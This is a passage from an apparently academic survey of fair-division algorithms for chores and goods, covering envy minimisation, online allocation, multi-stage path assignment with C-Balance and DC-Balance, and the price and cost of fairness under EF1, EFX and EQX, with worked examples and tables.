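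Second, the exact optimum is easy to find when there are as many items as agents. If every chore has a positive cost, leaving an agent with no chores would make another agent's ratio infinite, so each agent must do exactly one. An agent's ratio is then the cost of its own chore divided by the cost of the chore it finds least costly, no matter who does that chore. The problem reduces to matching agents with chores, for which fast methods exist.

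The third result is that, if the number of agents is not fixed, no fast method can guarantee a factor below 3/2 for goods unless P = NP, even if every good is worth 0, 1 or 3 to each agent. This result doesn't automatically apply to chores, because exchanging bundles turns a goods problem into a chores problem only when there are two agents.

A case with three chores illustrates the danger of minimising the ratio:

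| | Chore 1 | Chore 2 | Chore 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 98 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 49 | 49 | 2 |

The ratio is lowest when agent 1 does the first chore, agent 2 the second and agent 3 the third. Agent 2 then bears 49 and would bear 2 in agent 3's place, so the ratio is 24.5 and the envy is 47. If agent 1 instead does the first two chores, agent 2 does the third and agent 3 does nothing, nobody's envy is more than 2. A planner who minimises the ratio would still reject this allocation, because agent 3's empty bundle makes the ratio infinite.

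### Search by the agents themselves

A solver needs everyone's cost table in one place. Netzer, Meisels and Zivan (2015), in *Distributed envy minimization for resource allocation*, instead let the agents search together by exchanging messages. Their approach is meant for groups such as nurses dividing up shifts, where paying each other to swap may be unacceptable.

The agents act in a fixed order. Each claims some of the remaining items and sends the partial allocation to the agents before it, who reply with how much envy they would have. If the envy reported so far is as high as in the best complete allocation found, the agent withdraws its latest claim and tries another. When the first agent has no alternatives left, the best allocation found is optimal.

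In one example, two goods go to three agents. The first agent values only good 1, at 3. The second values good 1 at 3 and good 2 at 6. The third values only good 2, at 4. Initially, the first agent claims good 1, the second claims good 2, and the third gets nothing and reports an envy of 4. If the second agent left good 2 to the third, its own envy would be 6, so it backtracks. If the first agent gives up good 1, the total envy is 7 when the second agent takes both goods and 6 when it takes only good 1. The initial allocation is therefore the best, with a total envy of 4.

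This early rejection works for goods because once an agent has its bundle, its envy can only grow as the others receive more. With chores, its envy can only shrink as the others take on more, so high envy partway through does not rule out low envy at the end. The agents therefore need a different lower bound on the final envy. Suppose one of three agents has finished choosing, bears a cost of 7, and would bear a cost of 6 for all the remaining chores. At least one of the other two will end up with a bundle that would cost the first agent 3 or less, so the first agent's envy will be at least 4.

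For problems too large for a complete search, Netzer and colleagues use local search, which starts from some allocation and keeps making small improvements. A search that moves only one item at a time easily gets stuck. Suppose two agents each have a chore that costs them 3, while the other's chore would cost them 2. Both have an envy of 1, and exchanging the chores would end it. But moving either chore on its own gives one agent both, with an envy of 5. The method therefore alternates between single moves and exchanges along cycles of envy. It can be stopped at any time and gives the best allocation found so far, which may not be the best possible. Cornilly, Puccetti and colleagues (2021) instead treat large allocation problems as rearranging the columns of several matrices, and report good numerical results.

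### Items that arrive over time

A food bank has to pass on donations before it knows what will come next, and a dispatcher may have to assign each delivery as the order comes in. *How to Make Envy Vanish Over Time* (Benade, Kazachkov and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem for T goods, each worth between 0 and 1 to each of n agents. It considers the worst case, in which an opponent can choose the values after seeing all the earlier decisions.

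Drawing lots for every item keeps envy surprisingly low. Each item is equally likely to raise or lower one agent's envy of another, so the envy behaves like a random walk. With 10 agents and 10,000 items, the envy between two agents changes about 2,000 times and typically ends about 45 units from zero, while each agent receives about 1,000 items. In general, with T items and n agents, the largest envy grows roughly as √(T/n), so the envy per item approaches zero as T grows. The same reasoning applies to chores, because the walk is symmetric.

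For goods, Benade and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better against such an opponent. Some rules that sound more sensible do much worse, such as giving each item to the most envious agent or to whichever agent keeps the largest envy lowest. Benade and colleagues also found a rule that matches the lottery without using chance. For each possible recipient of an item, the rule calculates an upper bound on the probability that envy will end up large if a lottery assigns all later items. It then gives the item to the recipient with the lowest bound.

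The organiser can limit envy by waiting to see a whole batch of goods before allocating it. If T goods arrive in batches of b, envy then grows at most roughly as √(T/b), which is about 10 for 10,000 goods in batches of 100.

Halpern, Psomas and colleagues (2025), in *Online Envy Minimization and Multicolor Discrepancy*, consider a weaker opponent, who still chooses the worst possible values but must fix them in advance, so they can't depend on the random draws. For a fixed number of agents, envy then needs to grow only as √(log T), where T is the number of items. Up to a constant factor, this is about 3 for 10,000 items and 3.7 for a million. Their method keeps all the bundles close to equal in value to every agent. This limits the differences in both directions, so the method works for chores as well. For goods, they also prove that this growth rate can hardly be improved.

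Halpern and colleagues prove, for goods only, that envy is very likely to stay below a constant however many goods arrive, if the values are independent random draws from one distribution. Their method gives most goods to whoever values them most and uses the last few to reduce the envy this creates.

### Least envy against EF1 and EFX

With two agents, an allocation with the least envy also satisfies EFX, if we ignore chores that cost their owner nothing. If an agent were still envious after dropping a chore with a positive cost, we could reduce envy by giving that chore to the other agent, and then swapping the two bundles if the other agent became envious.

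With more agents this is no longer true. Shams and colleagues give an example with goods:

| | Good 1 | Goods 2, 3 and 4 | Good 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 20 | 2 each | 4 |
| Agent 3 | 13 | 1 each | 14 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 0 each | 30 |

Envy is lowest when agent 1 gets good 1, agent 2 gets goods 2, 3 and 4, agent 3 gets nothing and agent 4 gets good 5. Agents 1 and 2 could also swap bundles. Agents 2 and 3 each have an envy of 14. Agent 3 envies agent 2's three goods whichever one is disregarded, so the allocation isn't even EF1. Moving one of the three to agent 3 would satisfy EFX, but it would raise agent 2's envy by 2 and lower agent 3's by 1. The original allocation is better under every ordered weighted average whose weights never increase, including the maximum and the sum.

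The three chores in the earlier table lead to the same conflict on a larger scale. Giving each agent one chore satisfies EFX but leaves agent 2 with an envy of 47. The allocation with the least envy has a maximum envy of 2 but fails EF1, because agent 1 has two chores and would still envy agent 3, who has none, after dropping either one. There seems to be little reason to insist on EFX here.

Such conflicts seem to be rare. Shams and colleagues compared least-envy allocations with those that maximise the product of the agents' values, a rule called maximum Nash welfare. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, had proved its EF1 guarantee for goods. These are the percentages of the Spliddit problems in which each method's allocation had each property:

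| | Least maximum envy | Least sum of envy | Maximum Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | 65.4 | 65.4 | 57.2 |
| EFX | 90.0 | 92.7 | 90.9 |
| EFX, disregarding worthless goods | 98.5 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
| EF1 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 100 |
| Pareto-optimal | 77.1 | 79.2 | 100 |
| Envy-free and Pareto-optimal | 45.7 | 46.0 | 57.2 |

Maximising Nash welfare failed to find an envy-free allocation that existed in about 8% of the problems. The gap between the two methods was larger on random problems with 5 agents and 7 goods, where minimising envy found an envy-free allocation 48% of the time and maximising Nash welfare 17%. Every least-envy allocation in the reported random problems was EF1.

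The main weakness of minimising envy was that in more than a fifth of the Spliddit problems, another allocation would have made somebody better off and nobody worse off. This happened even when there was no envy, because the program ranks all envy-free allocations equally and may return a wasteful one. All these experiments used goods, and maximum Nash welfare has no known counterpart for chores.

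## Reducing cost gaps when tasks come in stages

Production costs often aren't additive, though most of the methods so far assume they are. A supplier that casts a car part in one plant and machines it in another must pay for transport between them, so the cost of using a machining plant depends on where the part was cast. J and colleagues study how to divide such work when it has a fixed series of stages. They give fast methods that keep envy within a known limit and also limit how much the total cost rises.

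### The multi-stage problem

The problem has n agents, such as the supplier's clients, and K stages with n workstations each. Every agent gets one workstation at each stage, and no two agents share one. An agent's path is its sequence of workstations. Each workstation connects to every workstation in the next stage, and each connection has a cost between 0 and M. The cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its K − 1 connections. A path costs the same whoever gets it, so envy here is the difference in cost between the most expensive and cheapest paths.

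The cheapest assignment is easy to find because the choice of connections between two neighbouring stages doesn't restrict the choice between the next two. One can therefore solve K − 1 separate matching problems, for which fast methods exist. But the resulting assignment can give the same agent an expensive connection every time.

In an example from J and colleagues, two agents share an upper and a lower row of workstations. Staying in the upper row costs M − δ per step, staying in the lower row costs nothing, and changing rows costs M. With 11 stages, M = 10 and δ = 1, a step costs 9 in total if both agents stay in their rows and 20 if they swap. The cheapest assignment therefore keeps one agent in the upper row for all ten steps, at a cost of 90, while the other bears no cost, so the envy equals the total cost.

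Suppose the agents change places on the sixth step. The first agent bears 5 × 9 + 10 = 55 and the second bears 10 + 4 × 9 = 46. The total cost rises from 90 to 101 and envy falls from 90 to 9. Changing places a second time can remove the remaining envy. Each agent then spends four steps in the upper row and changes rows twice, which costs each of them 56 and brings the total to 112.

Finding the assignment with the least envy is NP-hard, even with only two agents. The proof can be illustrated by turning the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 into a five-stage problem. In each stage after the first, every connection into one workstation costs that stage's number and every connection into the other costs 0. The two paths divide the numbers between them, so their costs are equal only if both groups of numbers have the same sum. Finding such a division is the Partition problem. Every assignment here has the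 same total cost, 10, so the problem stays hard even if the planner considers only the cheapest assignments. J and colleagues also prove that the problem is hard with only four stages if the number of agents can grow.

### Swapping two paths partway

For two agents, their algorithm C-Balance looks for one good place to swap:

1. Find the cheapest assignment and let ε be its envy. If ε is at most 2M, stop.
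2. Follow both paths from the start, keeping track of how much more the costlier one has cost so far. Find the first step on which this lead rises above ε/2.
3. On that step, have each agent cross to the other's path and follow it to the end.

The result never has an envy above 2M. Let a be the lead just before the chosen step and b the lead just after it on the original paths. One step can change the lead by at most M, so a lies between ε/2 − M and ε/2, and b lies between ε/2 and ε/2 + M. After the swap, the first agent has still paid a more than the second before the crossing. On the remaining steps the lead would have grown by ε − b, and the second agent now bears this difference. If crossing costs the first agent x and the second agent y, their final costs differ by

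a − (ε − b) + x − y = (a + b − ε) + (x − y).

Both brackets lie between −M and M, so the envy is at most 2M. In the example, a is 45, b is 54 and the crossings cost the same, so the envy is 45 + 54 − 90 = 9.

No method can guarantee a cost gap below 2M. Suppose there are two agents and three stages, and connections into or out of one of the two middle workstations cost M each, while those for the other cost 0. One agent has to use the costly workstation and has a total cost of 2M, while the other agent's total is 0.

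However, C-Balance can leave an envy of 2M even when a better assignment exists. Suppose M is 10 and there are again three stages, but now, in each of the last two stages, connections into one workstation cost 10. All other connections cost 0. Every assignment therefore costs 20 in total. If the method for finding the cheapest assignment happens to give one agent both costly workstations, the envy is 20, and C-Balance stops without swapping. Giving each agent one costly workstation would remove the envy at no extra cost.

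### What a swap costs

A swap replaces two connections with two others that cost at most M each, so it adds at most 2M to the total. C-Balance swaps only if the envy is above 2M, in which case the costlier path alone costs more than 2M. The swap therefore less than doubles the total.

J and colleagues call the ratio of their algorithm's total cost to the lowest possible total the "cost of fairness". They take the term from *Individual Fairness in Feature-Based Pricing for Monopoly Markets* (Das, Dhamal and colleagues, 2022), which uses it for the ratio of a monopolist's best expected revenue without a fairness rule to its best expected revenue with one. "Cost ratio" is a clearer name for assignments, because the algorithm's assignment may not be the cheapest fair one. In the 11-stage example, the ratio is 101/90, or about 1.12.

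The ratio can come very close to 2. Suppose M is still 10, but there are 202 stages and each step in the upper row costs only 0.1. The original costs are 20.1 and 0. C-Balance has the agents cross on the 101st step, after which each bears a cost of 20. The total rises from 20.1 to 40, and the agent who originally bore 20.1 saves 0.1.

That agent does at least gain something, and this is true of every swap C-Balance makes. Let c be the second agent's original cost, so that the first agent's was c + ε, and let q be what the chosen step cost on the second path. The first agent's new cost is

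c + a + x − q ≤ c + ε/2 + M,

because a is at most ε/2 and x − q is at most M. Similar calculations show that both new costs lie within M of the old average, c + ε/2. Since ε is more than 2M, both are below the old highest cost and above the old lowest one.

With two agents and whole-number costs, a planner can often do better than C-Balance by working through the stages in order. At each stage, the planner records every cost difference the two paths could have reached and the lowest total cost of reaching it. In the 11-stage example, there are at most 201 possible differences for each of the two ways the agents can occupy a stage. The finished list gives the cheapest assignment for every level of envy, including zero. Each additional agent makes the list much longer, so larger groups need a different approach.

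### More than two agents

DC-Balance, the version for larger groups, repeatedly applies C-Balance to the agents whose paths currently cost the most and the least. It stops when envy is at most (2 + α)M, where the planner chooses α > 0.

J and colleagues count the swaps in rounds, each of which reduces the envy from ε to at most ε/2 + M. After two agents swap, their costs are within M of the average of their old costs. Every other agent's cost lies between those old costs, so it differs from either new cost by at most ε/2 + M. The round is therefore over once the most or least costly path belongs to an agent that has already swapped in it. Until then, each swap involves two new agents, so a round has at most n/2 swaps, rounded down.

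Each round at least halves the amount by which envy exceeds 2M. If E is the envy of the cheapest assignment, the number of rounds needed is at most

p = log₂((E − 2M)/(αM)), rounded up.

Suppose ten agents start with an envy of 90 and M is 10. Reducing the envy to 25 means cutting the excess over 20 from 70 to 5, which takes at most four rounds and 20 swaps. Each swap adds at most 20 to the total cost, so the increase is at most 400. Reducing the envy to 21 could take seven rounds and 35 swaps, and add up to 700. If all costs are whole numbers, choosing α below 1/M guarantees an envy of at most 2M.

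The bound on the cost ratio is 1 plus the largest possible increase divided by the lowest total cost. It grows at most in proportion to n log(K/α). But more agents usually also mean a higher total to begin with, and J and colleagues show that n drops out of the bound if every connection costs at least some positive amount m. The cheapest assignment then costs at least n(K − 1)m, so the ratio is at most

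1 + pM/((K − 1)m).

(Their version leaves out K − 1 and is looser.) With 101 stages, M = 10, m = 1 and four rounds, this gives 1.4.

DC-Balance also limits the highest cost that any agent bears. In every assignment, the highest cost is at least the average cost of the cheapest assignment. The swaps raise the average by at most pM, and at the end the costliest path is less than (2 + α)M above the average. The highest cost is therefore less than (p + 2 + α)M above the lowest that any assignment could achieve. For the ten agents with a target envy of 25, this bound is 65.

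*Fairness in the k-Server Problem* (2025) uses the same kind of swap for k servers, such as repair vans, that travel to a known series of requests. The servers with the highest and lowest costs exchange all their remaining requests. Each swap adds at most twice the largest distance between two locations, which has the same role as M.

### The price of removing all envy

These cost bounds apply because the algorithms allow an envy of about 2M. If the planner requires the least possible envy, no constant limits the cost ratio. Suppose two agents have 12 stages, each step in the upper row costs 1, the lower row is free and changing rows costs 1,000. The cheapest assignment costs one agent 11 and the other nothing. The cheapest way to remove the envy is for the agents to swap rows on the middle step, which costs each of them 5 + 1,000 = 1,005. The total rises from 11 to 2,010, a ratio of about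 183, and the ratio would be higher still if changing rows cost more.

With more agents, each has to take a turn in the costly row, and the agent that starts there has to return to it so that every agent incurs the cost of entering once and the cost of leaving once. With three agents and 13 stages, the total cost rises from 12 to 6,009.

Both agents in the two-agent example, including the envious one, would prefer the original assignment. C-Balance would leave that assignment unchanged, because an envy of 11 is far below 2M.

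Minimising the highest cost also avoids this problem, since raising the cost of a low-cost path never helps. Bhaskar, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *On the Approximability of Train Routing and the Min-Max Disjoint Paths Problem*, study this objective for trains that must use separate tracks. One of their networks shows that equality can also add little to the total. With ten trains, the lowest total travel time is 9, all borne by one train, but for a total of 10 every train can have a travel time of 1. In the 11-stage example, minimising the highest cost gives the two agents costs of 55 and 46 instead of 56 each, which creates a little envy but lowers both costs.

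Bhaskar and colleagues also report that an exact method can quickly minimise the highest cost for a fixed number of paths in a network without loops, if the costs are small whole numbers.

### Tests against an integer program

J and colleagues tested DC-Balance on random problems in which each connection cost a whole number from 1 to 30. Some problems had 10 agents and 20 to 80 stages, and others had 40 stages and 2 to 20 agents. There were 500 problems of each size. They kept only problems whose cheapest assignment had an envy above 2M, so the results don't show how often a planner would need the algorithm.

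For comparison, the solver Gurobi looked for the cheapest assignment with an envy of at most 2M. Its integer program has a 0-or-1 variable for every combination of agent and connection, or 312,000 variables for 20 agents and 40 stages. The tests also included EDC-Balance, a variant that keeps swapping as long as envy falls.

| Method | Envy | Total cost | Average time with 20 agents and 40 stages |
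|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest assignment | Above 2M | Lowest | Less than DC-Balance |
| Integer program | At most 2M | Lowest within the envy limit | About 6,000 seconds |
| DC-Balance | At most 2M, close to the integer program | Higher than the integer program | About 0.02 seconds |
| EDC-Balance | Well below 2M | Higher than DC-Balance | More than DC-Balance |

DC-Balance was about 300,000 times as fast as the integer program at this size. Its running time grew in proportion to the number of agents and logarithmically with the number of stages, while the solver's time grew exponentially with the number of agents. The percentage that DC-Balance added to the total cost hardly depended on the number of agents and fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of stages. This fall makes sense because longer paths cost more, while the cost of a swap stays the same.

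The solver is slower partly because it has to find the cheapest assignment within the limit, which DC-Balance doesn't. The program also treats interchangeable agents as distinct, so with 20 agents every set of paths appears in 20! versions, or about 2.4 billion billion. Fixing each agent's first workstation would remove this repetition and might make the solver faster. A planner who has a few hours and expects to use the same assignment for a year may still prefer the solver, but reassigning work every few minutes requires something like DC-Balance.

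The random costs are also less structured than those of a real supply chain, where a remote plant is expensive to reach from almost anywhere. Swaps in a real supply chain could cost more or less than they did in the tests.

### Where the guarantees are weak

The bound of 2M depends on the single most expensive connection, even if no agent uses it. If one connection in the 11-stage example cost 50 instead of 10, M would be 50, and C-Balance would leave the envy at 90 because that is below 100. The swap on the sixth step would still be possible for an extra 11, provided the expensive connection was elsewhere. EDC-Balance is more useful in such cases, although it has no better guarantee. The bound is also uninformative with three stages or fewer, because no path can cost more than 2M.

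When there are more workstations than agents, J and colleagues first find the cheapest set of paths and then ignore every workstation not on those paths. The guarantees still hold for the remaining workstations, but an ignored workstation might have allowed a fairer assignment at little extra cost.

Some workstations may also be unable to follow others. An indirect route can sometimes replace a missing connection, though it raises M, but a bus driver can't start a shift that overlaps with the previous one. Dokka and Goerigk (2019), in *The Multi-level Bottleneck Assignment Problem*, study such restrictions to minimise the highest cost, in a model where costs belong to workstations instead of connections. They prove that with 12 stages, no fast method can guarantee a highest cost below five times the lowest possible one unless P = NP, and the factor grows with the number of stages. If any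 workstation can follow any other, fast methods can get as close to the optimum as desired.

Finally, all agents must have the same costs for the same tasks. The proof relies on each agent taking over exactly the cost the other would have borne when two agents swap the rest of their paths. This fails for Ana and Ben, since doing y and z costs her 7 and him 13. A swap that looks balanced by her costs could leave him with a much heavier burden. J and colleagues leave agents with different preferences to future work.

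## How much total cost fairness can add in the worst case

With two agents whose costs are the same, C-Balance never quite doubles the total cost. When agents' costs differ, fairness can add far more, because it may mean taking chores away from the only agent with low costs for them. Researchers measure the worst case in two ways. The price of fairness is the highest possible ratio of the lowest total cost of a fair allocation to the lowest total cost of any allocation. The cost of fairness is the largest possible difference between the same two totals. Both measures use costs scaled so that doing all the chores would cost each agent 1.

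For Ana and Ben, scaling changes how much removing envy adds to the total cost. In their original units, the cheapest allocation costs 10 and the envy-free one costs 14. After scaling, the envy-free allocation costs 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and no allocation costs less, so removing envy adds nothing.

### Ratio and difference on one instance

The two measures disagree most when the cheapest allocation costs almost nothing. Here is a small case of an example from Li and colleagues, with each agent's costs adding up to 1,000 for readability:

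| | Four small chores | Large chore |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 each | 996 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 250 each | 0 |

The cheapest allocation gives agent 1 the small chores and agent 2 the large one, for a total of 4. It isn't EF1, because agent 3 has nothing and agent 1 would still have three chores after dropping one. Agent 1 can't keep three small chores either, because one of the other agents would have at most one small chore and nothing else. In the cheapest EF1 allocation, agent 1 does two small chores and the others do one each, which costs 502. This is 125.5 times the minimum total, and the increase of 498 is about half of one agent's cost for doing every chore.

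Now suppose each small chore costs agent 1 only 0.01, and the large one correspondingly more. The two totals become 0.04 and 500.02. The ratio rises to about 12,500, a hundred times as high as before, although the difference has hardly changed. Reducing the cost of the small chores further can make the ratio arbitrarily large, while the difference never exceeds 500.

### Exact envy-freeness

*The efficiency of fair division* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2012) introduced the price of fairness and calculated it for exact envy-freeness. If agents can split chores, the price for two agents is only 9/8. In the worst case there are two chores, one costing the first agent 1 and the second agent 2/3, and the other costing them 0 and 1/3. The lowest-cost allocation gives each chore to the agent for whom it costs less, for a total of 2/3, but the second agent then bears more than half of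 what both chores would cost it, so it envies the first. Moving a quarter of the first chore to the first agent ends the envy and raises the total to 3/4.

When n agents share divisible chores, requiring an envy-free division can multiply the minimum total cost by at least (n + 1)²/(4n) in the worst case, which is about 3 for ten agents. Caragiannis and colleagues left the upper limit open.

With indivisible chores, the price for two agents is 2. An envious agent must bear more than half of its own total, so if the cheapest allocation has envy, it costs more than 1/2. An envy-free allocation gives each agent at most half of its total, so it costs at most 1. An example from Sun, Chen and Doan (2021), in *Fairness Criteria for Allocating Indivisible Chores*, comes close to this limit:

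| | Chore 1 | Chore 2 | Chore 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 50 | 1 | 49 |

The total cost is lowest, at 52, when agent 2 does the first two chores. Agent 2 then bears a cost of 51 but would bear only 49 with agent 1's chores, so its envy is 2. To remove this envy, one agent must do chore 1 alone and the other must do the rest, which raises the total to 100.

With three or more agents, the price has no limit. A third agent may be able to do most of the chores at no cost to itself, so that two others can envy each other while bearing almost nothing. Caragiannis and colleagues give a family of examples, of which this is one, with costs adding up to 600 for each agent:

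| | Chores 1 and 2 | Chore 3 | Chores 4 and 5 | Chore 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 200 each | 200 | 0 each | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 each | 1 | 200 each | 199 |
| Agent 3 | 0 each | 100 | 200 each | 100 |

In the allocation with the lowest total cost, agent 1 does chores 4, 5 and 6, agent 2 does chore 3, and agent 3 does chores 1 and 2. The total cost is 1, and the only envy is agent 2's envy of agent 3, which is also 1. Moving chore 6 from agent 1 to agent 3 removes this envy with the smallest possible increase in total cost, from 1 to 101. The allocation is then envy-free, but agent 3 is worse off by 100 and nobody is better off, since agent 1 still bears no cost and agent 2 still bears a cost of 1.

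For goods, the ratio can't exceed n if each agent's values add up to 1, because every envy-free allocation then has a total value of at least 1 and no allocation has a total above n. For chores, an envy-free allocation has a total cost of at most 1, but the lowest possible total can be close to 0, so the same argument doesn't bound the ratio.

The problem also doesn't arise if fairness means only proportionality, which requires that no agent bear more than 1/n of its own cost for all the chores. Any allocation with a total cost of 1/n or less is automatically proportional, so proportionality rules out the lowest-cost allocation only when its total cost is already above 1/n. Caragiannis and colleagues show that, for indivisible chores, requiring proportionality multiplies the lowest possible total cost by exactly n in the worst case. A low total cost doesn't guarantee that an allocation is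 envy-free, because an agent with a tiny burden can still envy someone with none.

All these figures leave out instances that have no envy-free allocation. Many instances with indivisible chores have none, which is one reason to also ask how much EF1 and EFX can add to total cost.

### EF1 and EFX

For two agents, Sun and colleagues proved that the price of EF1 is 5/4 and the price of EFX is 2. Their example for EF1 has three chores, which cost the first agent 0, 150 and 150 and the second agent 98, 101 and 101. The cheapest allocation gives the first chore to the first agent and the other two to the second, for a total of 202. This narrowly fails EF1, because after dropping one chore the second agent would still bear 101, more than the 98 it would bear for the first agent's chore. To satisfy EF1, the first agent has to take one of the second agent's chores, which raises the total to 251,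 or 1.24 times the minimum. The ratio approaches 5/4 as the second agent's three costs become more equal.

The earlier example with costs of 50, 49 and 1 also shows why EFX is more expensive than EF1. The allocation that costs 52 satisfies EF1 but not EFX, because even without chore 2, agent 2 would bear a cost of 50, compared with 49 for agent 1's bundle. The only EFX allocations are the two that cost 100.

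The price of EFX is at most 2, because two agents can always reach EFX at a total cost of at most 1. The agent who can split the chores more evenly, by its own scaled costs, divides them, and the other chooses. If they prefer different bundles, each bears at most half of its own total. If they prefer the same bundle, the chooser takes it. That bundle costs the chooser no more than it would cost the divider, because otherwise the chooser could have made the more even split. The two agents' costs therefore add up to at most the divider's cost for all the chores, which is 1.

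Even with two agents, the price of fairness can be higher if costs are not additive. Sun and colleagues consider submodular costs, where an extra chore adds less cost to a larger bundle, as an extra stop on a delivery round often does. The price of EF1 is then between 2 and 4, and the price of EFX is between 3 and 4, counting only instances where such allocations exist.

With three or more agents, the prices of EF1 and EFX for chores are both infinite. The five-chore example shows this for EF1, and EFX is stricter, so its price is at least as high. For goods, however, the price of EF1 is finite and grows roughly as the square root of the number of agents. It can be very low for small groups with simple preferences. For goods whose values can take only three levels, Kyropoulou and Voudouris (2025), in *The Price of EF1 for Few Agents with Additive Ternary Valuations*, found a price of 12/11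 for two agents and between 1.2 and 1.256 for three.

### Measuring the increase as a difference

The ratio is infinite for every standard, so a planner can't use it to choose among them. Li and colleagues therefore proposed the cost of fairness, which does differ between standards. They proved that the cost of EF1 is at most 1, meaning that EF1 never adds more to the total cost than one agent's cost of doing all the chores. It is also at least 1 − 1/n. In the five-chore example, the difference approaches 2/3, the value of 1 − 1/n for n = 3, if there are many small chores instead of four.

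The proof uses round robin, which always produces an EF1 allocation. When an agent picks in position k among n agents, its first pick costs it no more than its k-th least costly chore, because the others have taken at most k − 1 chores. Its second pick costs no more than its (n + k)-th least costly chore, and so on. The proof runs round robin n times, moving the first agent to the end of the order after each run. Each agent has every position once, so its limits over the n runs count each chore once and add up to 1. The total costs of the n runs therefore add up to at most n, so at least one run has a total cost of 1 or less.

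For Ana and Ben, both orders cost exactly 1 after scaling.

Giving all the chores to any single agent also produces a total of 1. The bound therefore means that some EF1 allocation has a total cost no higher than having one person do everything, which is useful only if that total would be acceptable. The proof also gives a limit for each instance. If the lowest-cost allocation has a scaled total of t, requiring EF1 adds at most 1 − t to the total and multiplies it by at most 1/t. A planner can calculate t by giving each chore to whoever minds it least. For Ana and Ben, t is 0.95, so EF1 could add at most 0.05. The same limit applies to an envy-free allocation, where one exists, because no agent bears more than 1/n of its own total.

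Standards based on equal costs differ in how much they can add to the total. The cost of EQ1 is also at most 1. Li and colleagues start from the allocation with the lowest total cost and repeatedly move a chore from an agent whose cost is too high to whichever of the agents with too little work minds it least. At least one agent stays in that second group until the last move. Each moved chore costs its new owner no more than it would cost that agent, and every other chore is still with whoever minds it least. The final total is therefore at most that agent's cost for all the chores, which is 1.

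EQX is far more expensive. The smallest case of Li and colleagues' example has two agents:

| | Chore 1 | Chore 2 | Chore 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 97 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 97 | 2 |

If agent 1 does chores 2 and 3 and agent 2 does chore 1, their costs are 3 and 1, and neither envies the other. This allocation isn't EQX, because agent 1 would still bear a cost of 2 after dropping chore 2. Giving chore 3 to agent 2 instead fails for the same reason. EQX requires each agent to do the chore that costs it 97, and one of them to do chore 3 as well. The total cost rises from 4 to 196, almost as much as if each agent had done all three chores. With n agents, EQX can add nearly n times one agent's cost for all the chores, the most any standard could add.

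### Finding the cheapest EF1 allocation

The bound of 1 doesn't help much in finding the EF1 allocation with the lowest total cost. Li and colleagues proved that, with n ≥ 3 agents, no fast method can guarantee a total less than (n − 1)/(2n + 2) above the lowest EF1 total unless P = NP. This gap is 1/4 for three agents and approaches 1/2 as n grows. With four or more agents, no fast method can guarantee a total within any fixed ratio of the lowest EF1 total either.

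The proof relies on Partition. Three agents have to share two heavy chores and many small ones. For agents 1 and 2, each heavy chore makes up almost half of their total cost, and the small chores cost almost nothing. For agent 3, each heavy chore makes up a quarter of the total, and the small chores together make up half. The cheapest plan is for agent 3 to do both heavy chores while the others share the small ones. Agent 3 would still bear a quarter after dropping one heavy chore, so this plan is EF1 only if the small chores are split into two groups that each cost agent 3 exactly a quarter. If no such split exists, agent 1 or 2 has to do a heavy chore, which takes up about half of that agent's total, compared with a quarter of agent 3's. A method that always came within less than 1/4 of the lowest EF1 total could therefore be used to determine whether the split exists.

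The problem is easier with two agents. Finding the exact minimum is still NP-hard, but a fast method can come as close to it as desired. As before, exchanging the two bundles turns the problem into one about goods. The exchange preserves EF1, and the total cost before it and the total value after it add up to 2, so Li and colleagues could reuse an existing method for goods.

The difficulty varies with the standard in much the same way as the cost:

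| Standard | Highest ratio | Highest difference | Additive error that no fast method can get below |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF1 | Infinite for three or more agents | Between 1 − 1/n and 1 | (n − 1)/(2n + 2) for three or more agents |
| EQ1 | Infinite | Between 1 − 1/n and 1 | 1/2 for three or more agents |
| EQX | Infinite | n | n for two or more agents |

For EQX, this means no fast method is guaranteed to do better in the worst case than picking an arbitrary EQX allocation. For EF1, trying all n round-robin orders gives a total within 1 of the minimum, which leaves a gap between what fast methods can guarantee and what the proof rules out.

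### Tolerating some envy in machine scheduling

A planner who tolerates envy up to some factor can avoid much of the price. *The Price of Envy-Freeness in Machine Scheduling* (Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues, 2014) measures this effect for jobs divided among machines. Its objective is the makespan, the time at which the last machine finishes, so its price concerns the highest cost any agent bears, not the total. One machine k-envies another if its own jobs take it more than k times as long as the other's jobs would. Idle machines cause no envy, which suits a firm that hires some workers for a project at equal pay and worries only about envy among them. A k-envy-free schedule therefore always exists, since one machine can do all the jobs.

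Suppose two identical machines share two jobs, which take 101 and 100 minutes. If each machine does one job, the makespan is 101 minutes, but the machine with the longer job envies the other. If k is 1, the only schedule without envy gives both jobs to one machine and takes 201 minutes. Raising k to 1.01 allows the first schedule, which reduces the makespan to 101 minutes.

In the worst case, the price for identical machines falls as follows:

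| Tolerated factor k | Price |
|---|---|
| 1 | The number of machines or of jobs, whichever is smaller |
| Between 1 and 2 | At most 2k/(k − 1), for example 6 when k is 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 |

For k of 2 or more, the price is 1 + 1/k. To achieve it, Bilò and colleagues start from the best schedule and call its makespan 1. They merge the loads of any two machines if one machine could finish both by time 1. If every machine still in use then has a load of at least 1/k, none of them k-envies another. Otherwise, they move the smallest load to the machine with the next smallest, which then has a load of at most 1 + 1/k. That machine's load has at most doubled, and no other machine still in use has a smaller load than before, so any envy it now has is within a factor of 2.

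Fairness is harder to achieve when machines have different speeds. For m machines and k ≥ 2, the price is at most 3 or 2 + √(m/k), whichever is larger. With 100 machines and k = 4, the limit is 7.

A similar result holds when job times differ arbitrarily between machines and the organiser can also pay them. *Proportionally Fair Makespan Approximation* (2024) considers m machines arranged in a circle, each of which compares itself only with its neighbour on one side. If no machine may envy that neighbour, the makespan can exceed the best possible by a factor that grows roughly as log m/log log m. If the condition need hold only up to a factor of 1 − ε, a makespan within a factor of 1/ε of the best is always achievable. With a tolerance of 10% (ε = 0.1), that means at most 10 times the best makespan for any number of machines.

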